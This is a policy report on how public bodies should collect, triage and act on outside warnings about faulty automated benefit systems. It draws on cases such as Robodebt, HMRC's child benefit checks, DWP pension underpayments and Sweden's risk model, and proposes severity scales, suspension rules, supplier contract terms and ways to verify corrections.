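The city may already have some of the information it needs. One participant suggested that caseworkers who disagree with Avola might have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check. If so, these justifications are a record of suspected errors that the city uses only to supervise caseworkers. Sorting them by the rule involved could show where the tool goes wrong.

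What caseworkers learn about a tool's faults tends to stay with them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency, where caseworkers did "repair work" to restore procedures that faulty tools had disrupted. Such repairs help the family a caseworker is serving, but if staff always work around a fault, the person who could request a change may never hear of it.

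### When nobody adds up the complaints

Auditors have documented a similar failure in a DWP service with little automation. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021), the DWP estimated that it had underpaid 134,000 pensioners and would have to repay more than £1 billion. The earliest error it had found dated from 1985. Caseworkers had to set reminders to review a pension at certain points, such as a spouse's retirement or the pensioner's 80th birthday, and often failed to set or act on them.

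The DWP's quality checks missed the problem because they looked at recent changes to a case, not at the whole payment. Its sampling also missed the problem, because the sums lost in any one year were small compared with total spending. The auditors' shorter account, *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension*, adds that the DWP had no way to review how many people were complaining about the same issue.

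From January 2020, Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, and Tanya Jefferies, a journalist at This is Money, collected examples of underpaid pensioners and sent them to the DWP. In May they published an estimate of the underpayments. The DWP confirmed a significant problem in August, after scanning its whole system for people who might be affected. It could have run that scan years earlier if someone had asked whether the individual errors had a common cause. The National Audit Office recommended that the DWP ask this about every underpayment it finds.

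### A working intake procedure

Rao and colleagues list who should monitor a deployed system among the questions the field has not settled. Inside a public body, the most practical answer is to name one official as the owner of each system. This official receives every warning about the system, has a budget for changes and can stop it without asking permission.

HMRC's child benefit checks had no such owner. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff had felt empowered to change the process at a working level. HMRC's internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of those changes. A directorate that supports customer service took over the process in January 2026.

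The owner needs a single log for complaints, successful appeals, MPs' letters, charities' reports and corrections by staff. Each entry should include the date of the disputed decision and its stage in the process. Sidhu and colleagues recommend giving the first report a number that later reports can cite, and marking facts as known, estimated or unknown. A charity could then report a suspected fault before proving the cause, and quote the number when following up.

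Once a week, an analyst reads the new entries alongside the old ones and looks for a common cause. She also needs a dated record of every change to the software, its settings and its data, to see whether complaints began after an update. The record has to include changes made by other organisations, such as the Home Office's longer search of travel data, which HMRC noticed late.

The department should answer the sender by a fixed deadline, even if it is still investigating. The deadline can depend on how serious the warning is. In a useful reply, the department states what it has checked and found, what it will do next and who is responsible.

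Sidhu and colleagues found no standard severity classes for AI incidents, so each public body has to write its own. The following illustrative scale would suit a system that can stop or reduce payments.

| Level | Test | What the owner does | Reply to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | A confusing letter or short delay, with no loss | Adds it to the weekly review | 20 working days |
| 2. Individual harm | One person has lost money or has a false record | Repairs the case within 5 working days and searches for similar ones | 10 working days |
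| 3. Possible pattern | Three cases from at least two offices seem to have the same cause | Checks a random sample within 3 working days | 5 working days |
| 4. Urgent | A proven fault will affect other people, or someone is about to lose housing, food or care | Restores urgent payments the same day and applies the stop rule if others are at risk | 1 working day |

The housing letter belongs at level 4 because it contains two files with the same false entry and the housing association's confirmation that it sent correct data, and because another 300 households may lose their support on 30 June. The network's deadline of 26 June is therefore generous.

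### A rule for stopping the system

A manager who has promised savings from an AI system will find it hard to decide impartially whether complaints are serious enough to stop it. HMRC expected its travel-data checks to return £14 for every £1 spent, when the government usually asks for at least £3 per £1 from such work. Writing a rule before launch for when to stop the system makes it harder to explain away bad results.

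An illustrative rule for the housing program could require the owner to suspend automatic cancellations if either of these conditions is met:

- A documented case proves a fault that will harm other people before staff can repair it.
- Staff re-examine 50 randomly chosen cancellations from the past month and find that at least 10 were wrong.

The housing letter meets the first condition, so the department does not need to wait for a sample. The second condition covers warnings that suggest a pattern but do not prove its cause. The threshold for suspension determines how often the department will stop a tolerable system and how often it will leave a bad one running. The table shows the chance of suspension under two possible thresholds.

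| True share of cancellations that are wrong | Suspend at 10 or more out of 50 | Suspend at 8 or more out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 20% | 56% | 81% |
| 30% | 96% | 99% |

If the department considers an error rate of 10 percent just tolerable, the stricter test will rarely stop the program unnecessarily, but it will miss a 20 percent error rate almost half the time. A threshold of eight catches more bad systems but also raises more false alarms. The department has to choose between these risks, and it should publish its choice.

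The rule also depends on staff being able to tell quickly whether a decision was wrong. In the child benefit checks this often took months, but payroll records could have settled some cases at once. Those records eventually cleared 22 percent of the claimants whose payments HMRC had suspended. If HMRC had checked the payroll records of 50 of these claimants chosen at random, a threshold of 10 would have had about a 70 percent chance of stopping the programme, and a threshold of eight about a 90 percent chance.

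Often the public body can stop only the harmful step and leave the rest of the system running. The housing program can keep comparing claims with the landlords' file as long as a person reviews each case before any payment stops. Stopping a tool that helps caseworkers approve claims, such as Avola, may delay the first payment to people who have no money. The rule should therefore specify the fallback, and staff should practise it before they need it.

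Any owner or duty manager should be able to suspend the harmful step, but restarting it should require a senior official's signature and evidence that the repair works. The restart can be gradual, as HMRC's was in 2026.

### The cost of a false alarm

When a public body stops a system that works properly, staff have to do its work by hand, fraud or error may continue for longer, and people waiting for a decision may wait even longer. Frequent false alarms also make staff less likely to take the next warning seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue.

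Pausing HMRC's child benefit suspensions for two weeks at the beginning of October 2025 would have cost roughly £500,000, some of which HMRC could have recovered later. HMRC suspended payments to about 14,200 more claimants that autumn. If 39 percent of them were ineligible, as in the rollout overall, the pause would have let about 5,500 ineligible claimants keep payments of £45 a week each for two more weeks. The rollout's estimated gross savings were £60 million. HMRC could have used the pause to check payroll records before suspending more claimants, and spared about 3,200 eligible families a suspension.

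HMRC eventually called a halt that lasted four months. The first rollout saved less than half of the £128 million HMRC had assumed for 2025–26, which the National Audit Office attributes to HMRC completing fewer enquiries than planned. Fear of losing savings is therefore a poor reason to delay a brief early pause, because a later crisis may force a much longer one.

By the same reasoning, a pause is worthwhile when the probability that the warning is right exceeds *C*/*H*, where *C* is the cost of pausing and *H* is the value of the harm avoided if the warning is right. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose reviewing the housing cancellations by hand for two weeks costs £10,000, and a real fault would cost 300 households £200 each in bank charges, phone calls and appeals, or £60,000 in total. The department should then pause if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that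 the warning is right. The £60,000 leaves out evictions and distress, so the probability needed to justify a pause is probably lower.

Sidhu and colleagues suggest setting tolerances for false alarms and missed incidents in advance, recording both, and revising the thresholds regularly and after any major change to the system. They also recommend merging duplicate alerts to save staff time, but the merging rules must not hide severe alerts or new kinds of problem. A public body could apply this to complaints by grouping fifty letters about a known fault while still sending a letter about an unfamiliar fault to the analyst the same day.

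### What to put in the supplier's contract

The owner can order a suspension, but often only the supplier can repair the software. If the contract treats every repair as a paid change request, the owner has a financial reason not to request one. The contract should therefore require the supplier to repair, at its own expense, software that breaks the law or departs from the agreed specification, while the public body pays for updates needed because Parliament has changed the law. The contract should also let the public body suspend the software without a penalty.

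Repair times can follow the severity scale. For a level 4 fault, for example, a contract might require an engineer to respond the same day, provide a temporary fix within two working days and deliver a tested repair within ten. The supplier would also have to hand over logs and the history of software versions, announce updates before installing them, and tell the public body when another customer reports the same fault. The contract should also rule out any confidentiality clause that stops the public body from publishing what went wrong, because the other terms are of little use under such a clause.

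Contracts for transcription tools need further terms, because the supplier's product may run on another company's language model. Sidhu and colleagues found that only six of 11 leading AI developers explicitly described a channel for reporting problems in their published safety frameworks. The others may have channels that their frameworks don't mention, but a council cannot count on that. The contract should require the supplier to pass reports on to the model's developer and to warn the council before changing models.

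Suppliers may object that such terms expose them to unlimited costs and will raise prices or exclude small firms. Capping their liability would address much of this objection, but the cap should not limit what the public body repays to claimants, who did not choose the supplier.

A public body that builds its own software needs equivalent commitments from its technical staff. The same applies when one department supplies data to another. The cross-government board that approved HMRC's use of travel data has since introduced an annual check in which public bodies must declare any changes they have made.

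### Checking that the correction works

Testers can begin by running the reported cases through the repaired program. For the housing program, they would enter the five clients' tenancies and confirm that the clients' support continues. They also need to test tenancies that really ended, because a program that never stops any payment would pass the first test. The supplier should keep all these cases and rerun them after every update, because an update may bring the old fault back.

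Text generators need repeated tests because their output varies. If a transcription tool adds a false statement in one out of ten drafts of the same conversation, a test of a single draft has a 90 percent chance of missing the error. Testers would need to check 29 drafts to bring that chance below 5 percent.

A fall in the number of reports is encouraging only if other explanations can be ruled out. In the housing case, reports will drop when the association finishes renumbering its tenancies, whether or not anyone has repaired the program. They may also drop because a charity has lost its funding, or because advisers have heard that the department fixed the problem and stopped reporting it. The network can compare reports about the cancellations with the same advisers' reports on other subjects to see whether reporting has fallen generally. The department can supply monthly cancellation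 figures so that both sides can see whether reports per cancellation have fallen. Sorting reports by the date of the decision also helps, because clients may report an old decision months after the repair.

Neither test covers people who never complained. Staff should re-examine a random sample of decisions made since the repair, including decisions about people who gave up their claims. If they check 150 decisions and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 2 percent. An independent reviewer should recheck some of the sample, since staff can repeat the original mistake.

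In the state pension case, the National Audit Office found that complex rules and manual work had led to errors in the correction process as well. The Department for Work and Pensions may also have wrongly told some pensioners that their payments were right. People whom a department has already reassured would probably stop asking, so they belong in the sample.

The owner should publish the outcome, including the cause, the number of people affected, the repair and the evidence that it works. A template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues defines an incident's end date as the day the system returned to normal. That is too early for a fault in a benefit system, because the people it harmed may still be waiting for their money. The department should also publish the dates when it stopped the harm and when it repaid the last person it could find.

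### Finding people who never complained

A look-back exercise is easiest when the department can identify the affected people from its own records. The housing department could search for every payment that stopped because of the landlords' file and check whether the tenant still lived at the address. It should order staff to preserve these records as soon as it receives the warning. The DWP normally deletes a pensioner's records four years after the pensioner or their spouse dies, which made it harder to repay families.

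The DWP's state pension exercise relied on such a search. Staff reviewed the files of pensioners at risk and contacted those the DWP had underpaid. DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025) reports 130,948 underpayments, worth £804.7 million, close to the number of people the department had predicted. Staff found underpayments in more than a third of the cases they reviewed for the over-80s, but only about one in nine for widowed pensioners. The exercise began in January 2021 and took more than four years, although in September 2021 the DWP had expected to finish by the end of 2023.

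The search was less successful when people had to apply. Some parents and carers had lost pension because their National Insurance records lacked Home Responsibilities Protection, a scheme that protected the pensions of people looking after children or relatives. According to DWP research, HMRC wrote to people who might be affected, inviting them to apply for a correction. By March 2025 the DWP had identified 12,379 underpayments. Jones (2025) reported in *Government ‘as good as gives up’ on mothers missing millions* that a few months later the DWP cut its estimate of the share of eligible people who would claim from 90 percent to 8 percent. The two exercises involved different errors and different people, so the contrast can't be put down to the letters alone, but it is a strong warning against assuming that people will claim money because a letter invites them to.

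HMRC's backdated child benefit exercise, which is separate from the travel-data checks, starts without a list of people to write to. In 2014 the government changed the rules for 16- to 19-year-olds educated outside school or college in England. *Backdated Child Benefit payments* (Cumins, 2026) explains that the new wording accidentally removed a requirement that they study for more than 12 hours a week. According to Contact's *Were you wrongly refused Child Benefit or Tax Credits?* (2026), some HMRC staff kept applying the old requirement and refused families who were legally entitled to the money. HMRC thinks about 500 families lost out.

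HMRC opened the exercise on 1 October 2025. In January 2026 Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that HMRC could not identify the families from its records because they might not have had an active claim. HMRC therefore depends on the families to come forward. It sent information to welfare rights organisations before the launch, and other departments helped it reach home-schooling networks and local councils. Livermore expected the publicity to continue until October 2026.

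In May 2026 Contact, a charity for families with disabled children, reported that HMRC itself had been able to find only a very small number of the families. On its advice page, the charity explains who may qualify, how far back HMRC can correct a decision, and what evidence HMRC may ask for. HMRC can correct child benefit decisions going back to 2014, but tax credit decisions only from March 2019. A parent may need a letter from the council confirming that the education was suitable.

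Councils may offer a better way to find these families. They had to assess the education as suitable for a family to qualify, so some may still have lists of the young people concerned. A council could write to those families without giving HMRC their names, and offer the confirmation letter at the same time. Many recipients would not be owed anything, and some councils will have deleted their records. But a parent whom HMRC refused years ago has little reason to look for an announcement about child benefit, whereas a letter from the council could tell her that the refusal may have been wrong.

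## What happened in past cases

HMRC accepts that it made a mistake, so it is looking for the families it wrongly refused. In the best-known disputes over automated benefit systems, public bodies often took years to admit their mistakes.

The table compares eight of these disputes. The time runs from an early outside warning to the first change that stopped the disputed practice for most of the people affected, even if the public body later resumed it. The correction column uses the five levels, from 1 (one repaired case) to 5 (a withdrawn system).

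| System | Early outside warning | Route | First official response | Correction | Time | What tipped the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | December 2016: people with debt letters, and journalists | Ombudsman, tribunal, Federal Court | Defended the debts | 5 in 2019, refunds from 2020 | 3 years | A test case the government expected to lose |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | September 2023: the department's outside lawyers | Legal advice, later the Ombudsman | Sought more advice and carried on | 4 in 2024, partly reversed in 2026 | 10 months | Draft legal advice |
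| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2014: a lawyer for the parents | Ombudsman, press, parliament, courts | Kept demanding repayment | 3 in 2019, compensation later | 5 years | A change of course by the highest administrative court, amid political pressure |
| Home-care hours, Arkansas | 2016: disabled people and their lawyers | State court | Defended the algorithm | 5 | Nearly 3 years | A court ruling |
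| Unemployment fraud, Michigan | April 2015: a federal lawsuit | Courts and press | Defended the system | 3 in 2015, refunds later | About 5 months | Probably the lawsuit |
| Universal credit paydays, UK | 2018: claimants' lawyers | Courts | Said the calculation was correct | 3 in 2020, for people paid monthly | Over 2 years | A Court of Appeal ruling |
| Family benefits risk score, France | By late 2023: a digital rights group and journalists | Highest administrative court | Left a formal request unanswered | 3 at most, in 2026 | At least 2 years | Unclear |
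| Parental benefit risk profile, Sweden | 2018: a government inspectorate | Inspectorate, press, data protection authority | Rejected the analysis | 5 in 2025 | 7 years, or 8 months from the press investigation | Disputed |

No public body in the table began by admitting a fault. The start dates are less certain than the end dates, because lawyers and advisers usually see cases before anyone publishes a warning. The median time for the eight systems depends on the start date chosen for the Swedish case: it is a little over two and a half years if the warning dates from 2018, and a little over two years if it dates from 2024.

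### Robodebt: the warnings were right from the start

Robodebt compared the earnings Australian benefit claimants had reported with the income in their tax records. Claimants reported earnings every fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the software divided it evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the second half. The software spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, so it counted A$6,500 as income she had hidden while on benefits and calculated a debt. To get rid of the debt, she had to find old payslips. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automating Public Services* that the scheme made people prove their innocence when the state should have had to prove that they owed anything.

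By the start of 2017, people who received the letters, and journalists who spoke to them, had identified the averaging as the fault. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would not be lawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against his decision or apply it to anyone else. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so later claimants' advisers could not cite this one.

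The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the scheme in April 2017, but mainly criticised how the department communicated with people and recommended improvements. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position. The scheme continued for more than two years after the Ombudsman's report.

Victoria Legal Aid brought the question of legality to the Federal Court in 2019. The department reduced the debt of Legal Aid's first client to zero, which left the court with little to decide. It did the same for the second client, Deanna Amato, but it had already taken her tax refund, and her claim for interest allowed the case to continue. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone. About a week later, with the government's agreement, the court declared Amato's debt invalid. In May 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721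 million.

More evidence from frontline organisations would probably not have ended the scheme sooner, because the fault was plain and widely reported. Until 2019, these organisations lacked a case in which someone had to rule on whether the whole scheme was legal. Carney could decide only one person's debt at a time, and the Ombudsman could only make recommendations.

### A narrow victory over paydays

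CPAG won a universal credit test case brought by four single mothers who were paid monthly. Another firm represented three of them. If payday fell on a weekend, the employer paid early, so two months' wages could land in one assessment period and none in the next.

Universal credit ignores a fixed amount of a working parent's wages in each assessment period. A mother who receives no wages in one period and two pay packets in another cannot use the allowance in the first, and she does not get a double allowance in the second. Over the year, she receives less benefit than a colleague who earns the same but has a different assessment date.

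The DWP argued that its automated calculation needed a simple rule and that exceptions would be expensive. The High Court ruled for the women in January 2019, reading the regulations differently from the DWP. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected that reading but held that the DWP had acted irrationally in not solving the problem. New regulations took effect that November, allowing officials to move one of the two pay packets to another period.

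The correction did not cover people paid every four weeks, and a separate case suggests that a court might not help them either. A mother on four-weekly pay challenged the benefit cap, a limit on total benefits that does not apply to people who earn enough in a month. She worked enough hours at the minimum wage to qualify for the exemption, but her four-weekly pay fell short of the monthly threshold in most months. The High Court found this irrational too, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in October 2021. The case shows that a warning can describe a system's effects correctly and still fail to bring a correction because the law permits those effects.

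### Who received compensation

In Arkansas, an algorithm introduced in 2016 cut the hours of home care for many disabled people. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes one person who wrote to ask the state to switch it off and return to human assessments. Nobody in the state could explain why her hours had fallen. Litigation later revealed that the software had miscalculated the needs of people with cerebral palsy. A state court invalidated the algorithm in 2018, and officials had to develop a new way of allocating care. In a later settlement, the state paid US$460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing.

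Starting in October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS issue fraud findings without human review. It ended the practice a few months after lawyers filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, but kept the software. The agency later re-examined about 22,000 of the findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. Michigan's response looks quick in the table because the time is counted from the lawsuit, when people had already lived with the accusations for up to 18 months.

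Dutch parents waited longest before they received anything substantial. The tax authority had demanded back whole years of childcare benefit, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The national ombudsman recommended compensation for one group of parents in 2017. The highest administrative court stopped supporting this all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Johnson and colleagues describe payments of €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused. The authority used a risk model that took nationality into account, but its fraud teams and the strict reading of the law also caused much of the harm. Many of these families would have had the same debts even if the authority had removed the model in 2014.

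### Sweden: one dataset, two outcomes

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. It used machine learning to score applications for risk, and a high enough score triggered an investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), a government committee on privacy described the practice as "citizen profiling" in 2016, and the agency's data protection officer questioned its legality in 2020.

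The most specific early warning came in 2018 from the Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), an independent supervisory body. It analysed data on the people the model had selected and concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency using the model disputed the analysis and kept the model.

Journalists later asked the agency for data, but it refused. A senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" about a reporter in an email, apparently forgetting that the reporter was copied in. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains that the inspectorate still had the data behind its 2018 report and released it under freedom of information law. According to Amnesty International, the journalists used the data to test the model against six measures of fairness. In November 2024 they reported that the model wrongly flagged women, people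 with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others.

Försäkringskassan replied that the system complied fully with Swedish law. In February 2025 the social insurance minister told parliament that she assumed the agency was applying the law correctly (Tenje (2025), in *Svar på fråga 2024/25:728*). The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June. In September Försäkringskassan told IMY that the profile had been out of use for a little over a month.

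The inspectorate and the journalists had drawn similar conclusions from the same data, so new statistics can't be the main reason the agency rejected one warning and withdrew the model after the other. Publicity and the regulator's inquiry may explain the difference, but the agency gave other reasons. In Computer Weekly's article *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had stopped using the profile so that it could assess whether the profile complied with the EU AI Act. It also said it had no plans to bring the profile back, because employers now supplied data on absences that should make checks fairly accurate. These reasons are compatible with outside pressure, since an agency with a ready alternative has less reason to defend a model in front of a regulator for years.

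The withdrawal also led IMY to close its inquiry, because the processing it meant to examine had stopped (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The decision contains no finding on whether the profile was lawful, so another agency with a similar model can learn little from it.

### Australia's second failure

The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises Australian job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. They collect demerits, and those who keep missing tasks can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have their payments cancelled. After a cancellation, they must wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits.

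Before April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment at the last stage unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so someone had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the mistake to a belief in both agencies that the amendment merely described what they already did. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment.

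Services Australia nearly caught the error. In April 2021 it asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean, and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that nothing would change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Once the law was in force, quality checks missed the error because staff assumed the automated process was lawful.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, two months after the Robodebt royal commission reported, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July, without telling the public. The Ombudsman considered the delay unacceptable and thought DEWR had known enough to act in March.

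DEWR told the Ombudsman that the fault had affected 964 people since April 2022. If the cancellations were evenly spread over time, about 350 of them came after the lawyers' warning and about 140 after the draft advice. Another 45 people wrongly lost their payments to automatic cancellation after the pause.

Repairing the software also took a long time. In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found an error that kept people in the penalty stage for too long. The repair came out in 2023 and caused a new error that affected 73 people.

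Civil society did not cause the first pause. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare groups, took its concerns to the Ombudsman in December 2024, five months after the cancellations had stopped. It had also publicly demanded that the government suspend the whole framework. In March 2025 DEWR paused several other penalties over faults that had affected more than 10,000 people, according to an ACOSS statement carried by Medianet (2025). By then the press had reported several failures, and the Ombudsman had announced an investigation. Outside pressure may therefore have led DEWR to pause more penalties, though DEWR was also running its own legal reviews.

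The pause did not cover every penalty. ACOSS pointed out in August 2025 that hundreds of thousands of people were still having payments suspended each quarter. A suspended payment can also leave someone unable to pay the rent.

DEWR restored two of the paused powers on 26 October 2026. One allows it to cancel payments to people who do not re-engage within four weeks, and the other allows suspensions for refusing work. It expects to restore the rest in early 2027. In October 2026 it also began inviting people affected by wrongful cancellations to claim compensation, using its own records to identify those most likely to qualify. They still have to apply, but the DWP's pension letters suggest that many people don't respond to such invitations.

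In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) published a joint objection by five members of DEWR's reference group, including ACOSS. They said that the department had left their concerns largely unanswered. ACOSS also objected that the safeguards that a 2022 law requires for automated decisions were not yet in place. DEWR had finished consulting on a draft only the month before. Even as members of the reference group, these organisations could not delay the restart of payment cancellations.

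### France: a new model during the lawsuit

CNAF, which runs French family benefits, scores claimants to decide whom to check. It did not answer a formal request to stop, and under French law two months of silence counted as a refusal. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn that refusal, according to their brief by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group.

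CNAF had long refused to disclose the code of the model in use. In January 2026 it introduced a new model and published its code. It also published *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), which describes a new ethics committee and charter. According to La Quadrature du Net, five days after publishing the code, CNAF filed a brief that still defended keeping the current version secret.

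La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more organisations joined the case and that the coalition had obtained an internal 2025 CNAF study, covering both the old and new models, that recognised discriminatory effects. Publishing the code therefore helps outsiders but does not prove that claimants are better off. To show that, CNAF would need to publish whom the new model selects for checks and how many of those checks find an error.

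Minutes of CNAF's ethics committee suggest that a lawsuit can influence a public body before any ruling. In November 2025 members heard that scoring models carried a high risk of litigation across Europe, and that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025). They also discussed the risk that a court would treat the score as an automated decision even when a person took part. The minutes show that the committee discussed legal risk, but not that this risk led to the new model.

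The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). In April, CNAF still presented the new model as its tool for choosing whom to check (CNAF). The change of model complicated the case because the coalition had challenged a refusal from 2024, when the old model was in use. In January 2026 it had to ask CNAF for that model's code as well.

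### Mistaken and overstated warnings

Foxglove suspected that a DWP algorithm was unfairly targeting disabled people, but dropped the suspicion. This is the clearest example of one that did not hold up. The DWP changed nothing as a result, which was the right outcome if Foxglove was right to drop it. A list of abandoned systems would leave this case out, but it matters for judging how often warnings are right.

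Sometimes a warning correctly identifies a harm but misstates its size. In 2019 Australian news outlets reported that more than 2,000 people had died after receiving a Robodebt letter. The number came from official data, but it counted deaths from every cause among hundreds of thousands of recipients, so it could not show how many deaths the letters had caused. The royal commission later heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts. Their detailed accounts were much better evidence of serious harm than the total number of deaths.

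The size of the Targeted Compliance Framework's failure is also in dispute. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally, more than 300 times the Ombudsman's figure. The Ombudsman counted only one kind of cancellation, so the larger estimate can be right only if a great many cancellations under other rules were also unlawful. An organisation that cites the larger estimate should explain this, because otherwise the department can respond with the smaller number and appear to have refuted the complaint.

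### Two studies of many cases

Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. They searched news reports and official documents, and asked researchers and campaigners for examples, mostly in 2020. They studied 12 of the cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

More than half the systems (32) were in policing and justice, and 12 were for detecting fraud in welfare and benefits. Public bodies stopped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were coded as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. Excluding the bans and moratoriums, nearly three quarters of the systems were already in use when public bodies stopped them.

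Several factors could apply to one system, so the following numbers add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision to stop | Systems |
|---|---|
| The public body doubted the system's effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government organisation | 12 |
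| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Withdrawal by the company | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Civil society criticism appears in 43 percent of the cases, but this does not show how often such criticism succeeds, because Redden and colleagues did not include the systems that survived it. Nine of the 19 cases in the row for legal action were city councils passing bans, so at most ten were challenges like the one Legal Aid of Arkansas brought.

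Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted to end, of which 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. Those still in use include Takaful, which determines who receives cash assistance in Jordan. The researchers built a timeline for each case and found six kinds of event: critics discover the system or its harm, gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the owner; the owner or an authority makes a decision; and, if the system is abandoned, someone has to deal with the consequences. The order varies, and some cases skip a stage.

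In most cases where a system was abandoned, the organisation that developed or used it chose to stop. The cases that courts or enforcement agencies decided took much longer, often several years, and were expensive. Lawyers in a dispute over Idaho's home-care budgets spent 2,000 hours, and more than US$40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement. By contrast, Oregon decided to drop a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, despite four years of work on the tool.

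Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Systems that other procedures depended on were also harder to remove. These patterns fit the benefits cases fairly well. A claimant cannot choose a different tax authority, and Arkansas could not simply switch off its algorithm while thousands of people still needed their care allocated.

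Johnson and colleagues also report that private exchanges were less likely than public ones to resolve a complaint. This is weak evidence against quiet liaison, because their method could hardly have detected liaison that succeeded. They chose cases with plenty of public documents, and a meeting that leads to a corrected letter may leave none. Their example of a private exchange, between a user and the video-call company Zoom, became known because the user had posted about it.

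Their strongest finding for frontline organisations is that most owners who abandoned a deployed algorithm did not reconsider its past decisions, and most paid no compensation. The product can also stay on the market after a customer drops it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

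The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both include PredPol and SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system, and both relied heavily on the press. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people. The Hague court that stopped SyRI in 2020 ruled that the legislation violated the right to privacy, but it made no finding of false predictions. Such errors are easy to make when two scandals in the same country become public within a year of each other.

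### What the record leaves out

Public pressure can look more effective than private contact because its results are easier to find. Suppose charities raise 100 problems in public and another 100 in private, and each route leads to 30 corrections. If researchers find 90 percent of the public corrections but only 10 percent of the private ones, they will count 27 public corrections and three private ones. Nine out of ten known corrections will have followed public pressure, although both routes worked equally well.

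How often warnings lead to quiet corrections, and how often they fail, is unknown. CPAG's monthly reports to advisers show that quiet corrections happen, since the DWP rewrote its guidance in 2025 without a scandal. Neither study would normally include a change of this size, because both looked for systems that public bodies had paused, banned or abandoned. Studies can also miss failed warnings, such as a caseworker's email about a fault that gets no reply.

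Timing is also weak evidence of cause. A newspaper may publish because an official has told it that a decision is coming, and a public body may have several reasons to give up a system. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that organisations probably had motives their public documents did not mention. Dated internal records can help. In the Ombudsman's investigation, they showed that a pause that might otherwise have been credited to ACOSS had begun months before it complained.

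### Quick and slow corrections

The next table divides the eight systems by whether the disputed practice stopped within a year. Sweden is in the quicker group because the count starts from the journalists' report in 2024. Counting from 2018 would move it to the slower group.

| Feature | Within a year: Michigan, Targeted Compliance Framework, Sweden | Longer: Robodebt, Netherlands, Arkansas, universal credit, France |
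|---|---|---|
| The public body defended the practice | 2 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Critical press coverage came before the change | 2 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| The public body could stop the disputed step without building a replacement | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| The change followed a court ruling, or a case the government expected to lose | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 |

Court cases are the clearest difference between the two groups, but they may be a result of the delay as much as a cause, because a claim never reaches judgment if the public body concedes early. Michigan ended its automatic fraud findings while a lawsuit was pending, so the threat of a ruling can also lead to a quick correction.

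Having a fallback probably helped public bodies make corrections. Michigan's staff could review fraud cases themselves, Sweden had the employers' data, and HMRC could turn to payroll records when it halted its child benefit checks within weeks. But a fallback is not enough if the public body wants to keep the practice. Australia could have stopped averaging incomes at any time, but did so only when it was about to lose in court.

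Publicity did not predict how quickly the systems in this group were corrected. Robodebt was national news within weeks but lasted three years, while DEWR stopped its first cancellations before the press noticed them. Publicity may still matter in individual cases, as it probably did in Sweden, but eight systems are too few to estimate its effect.

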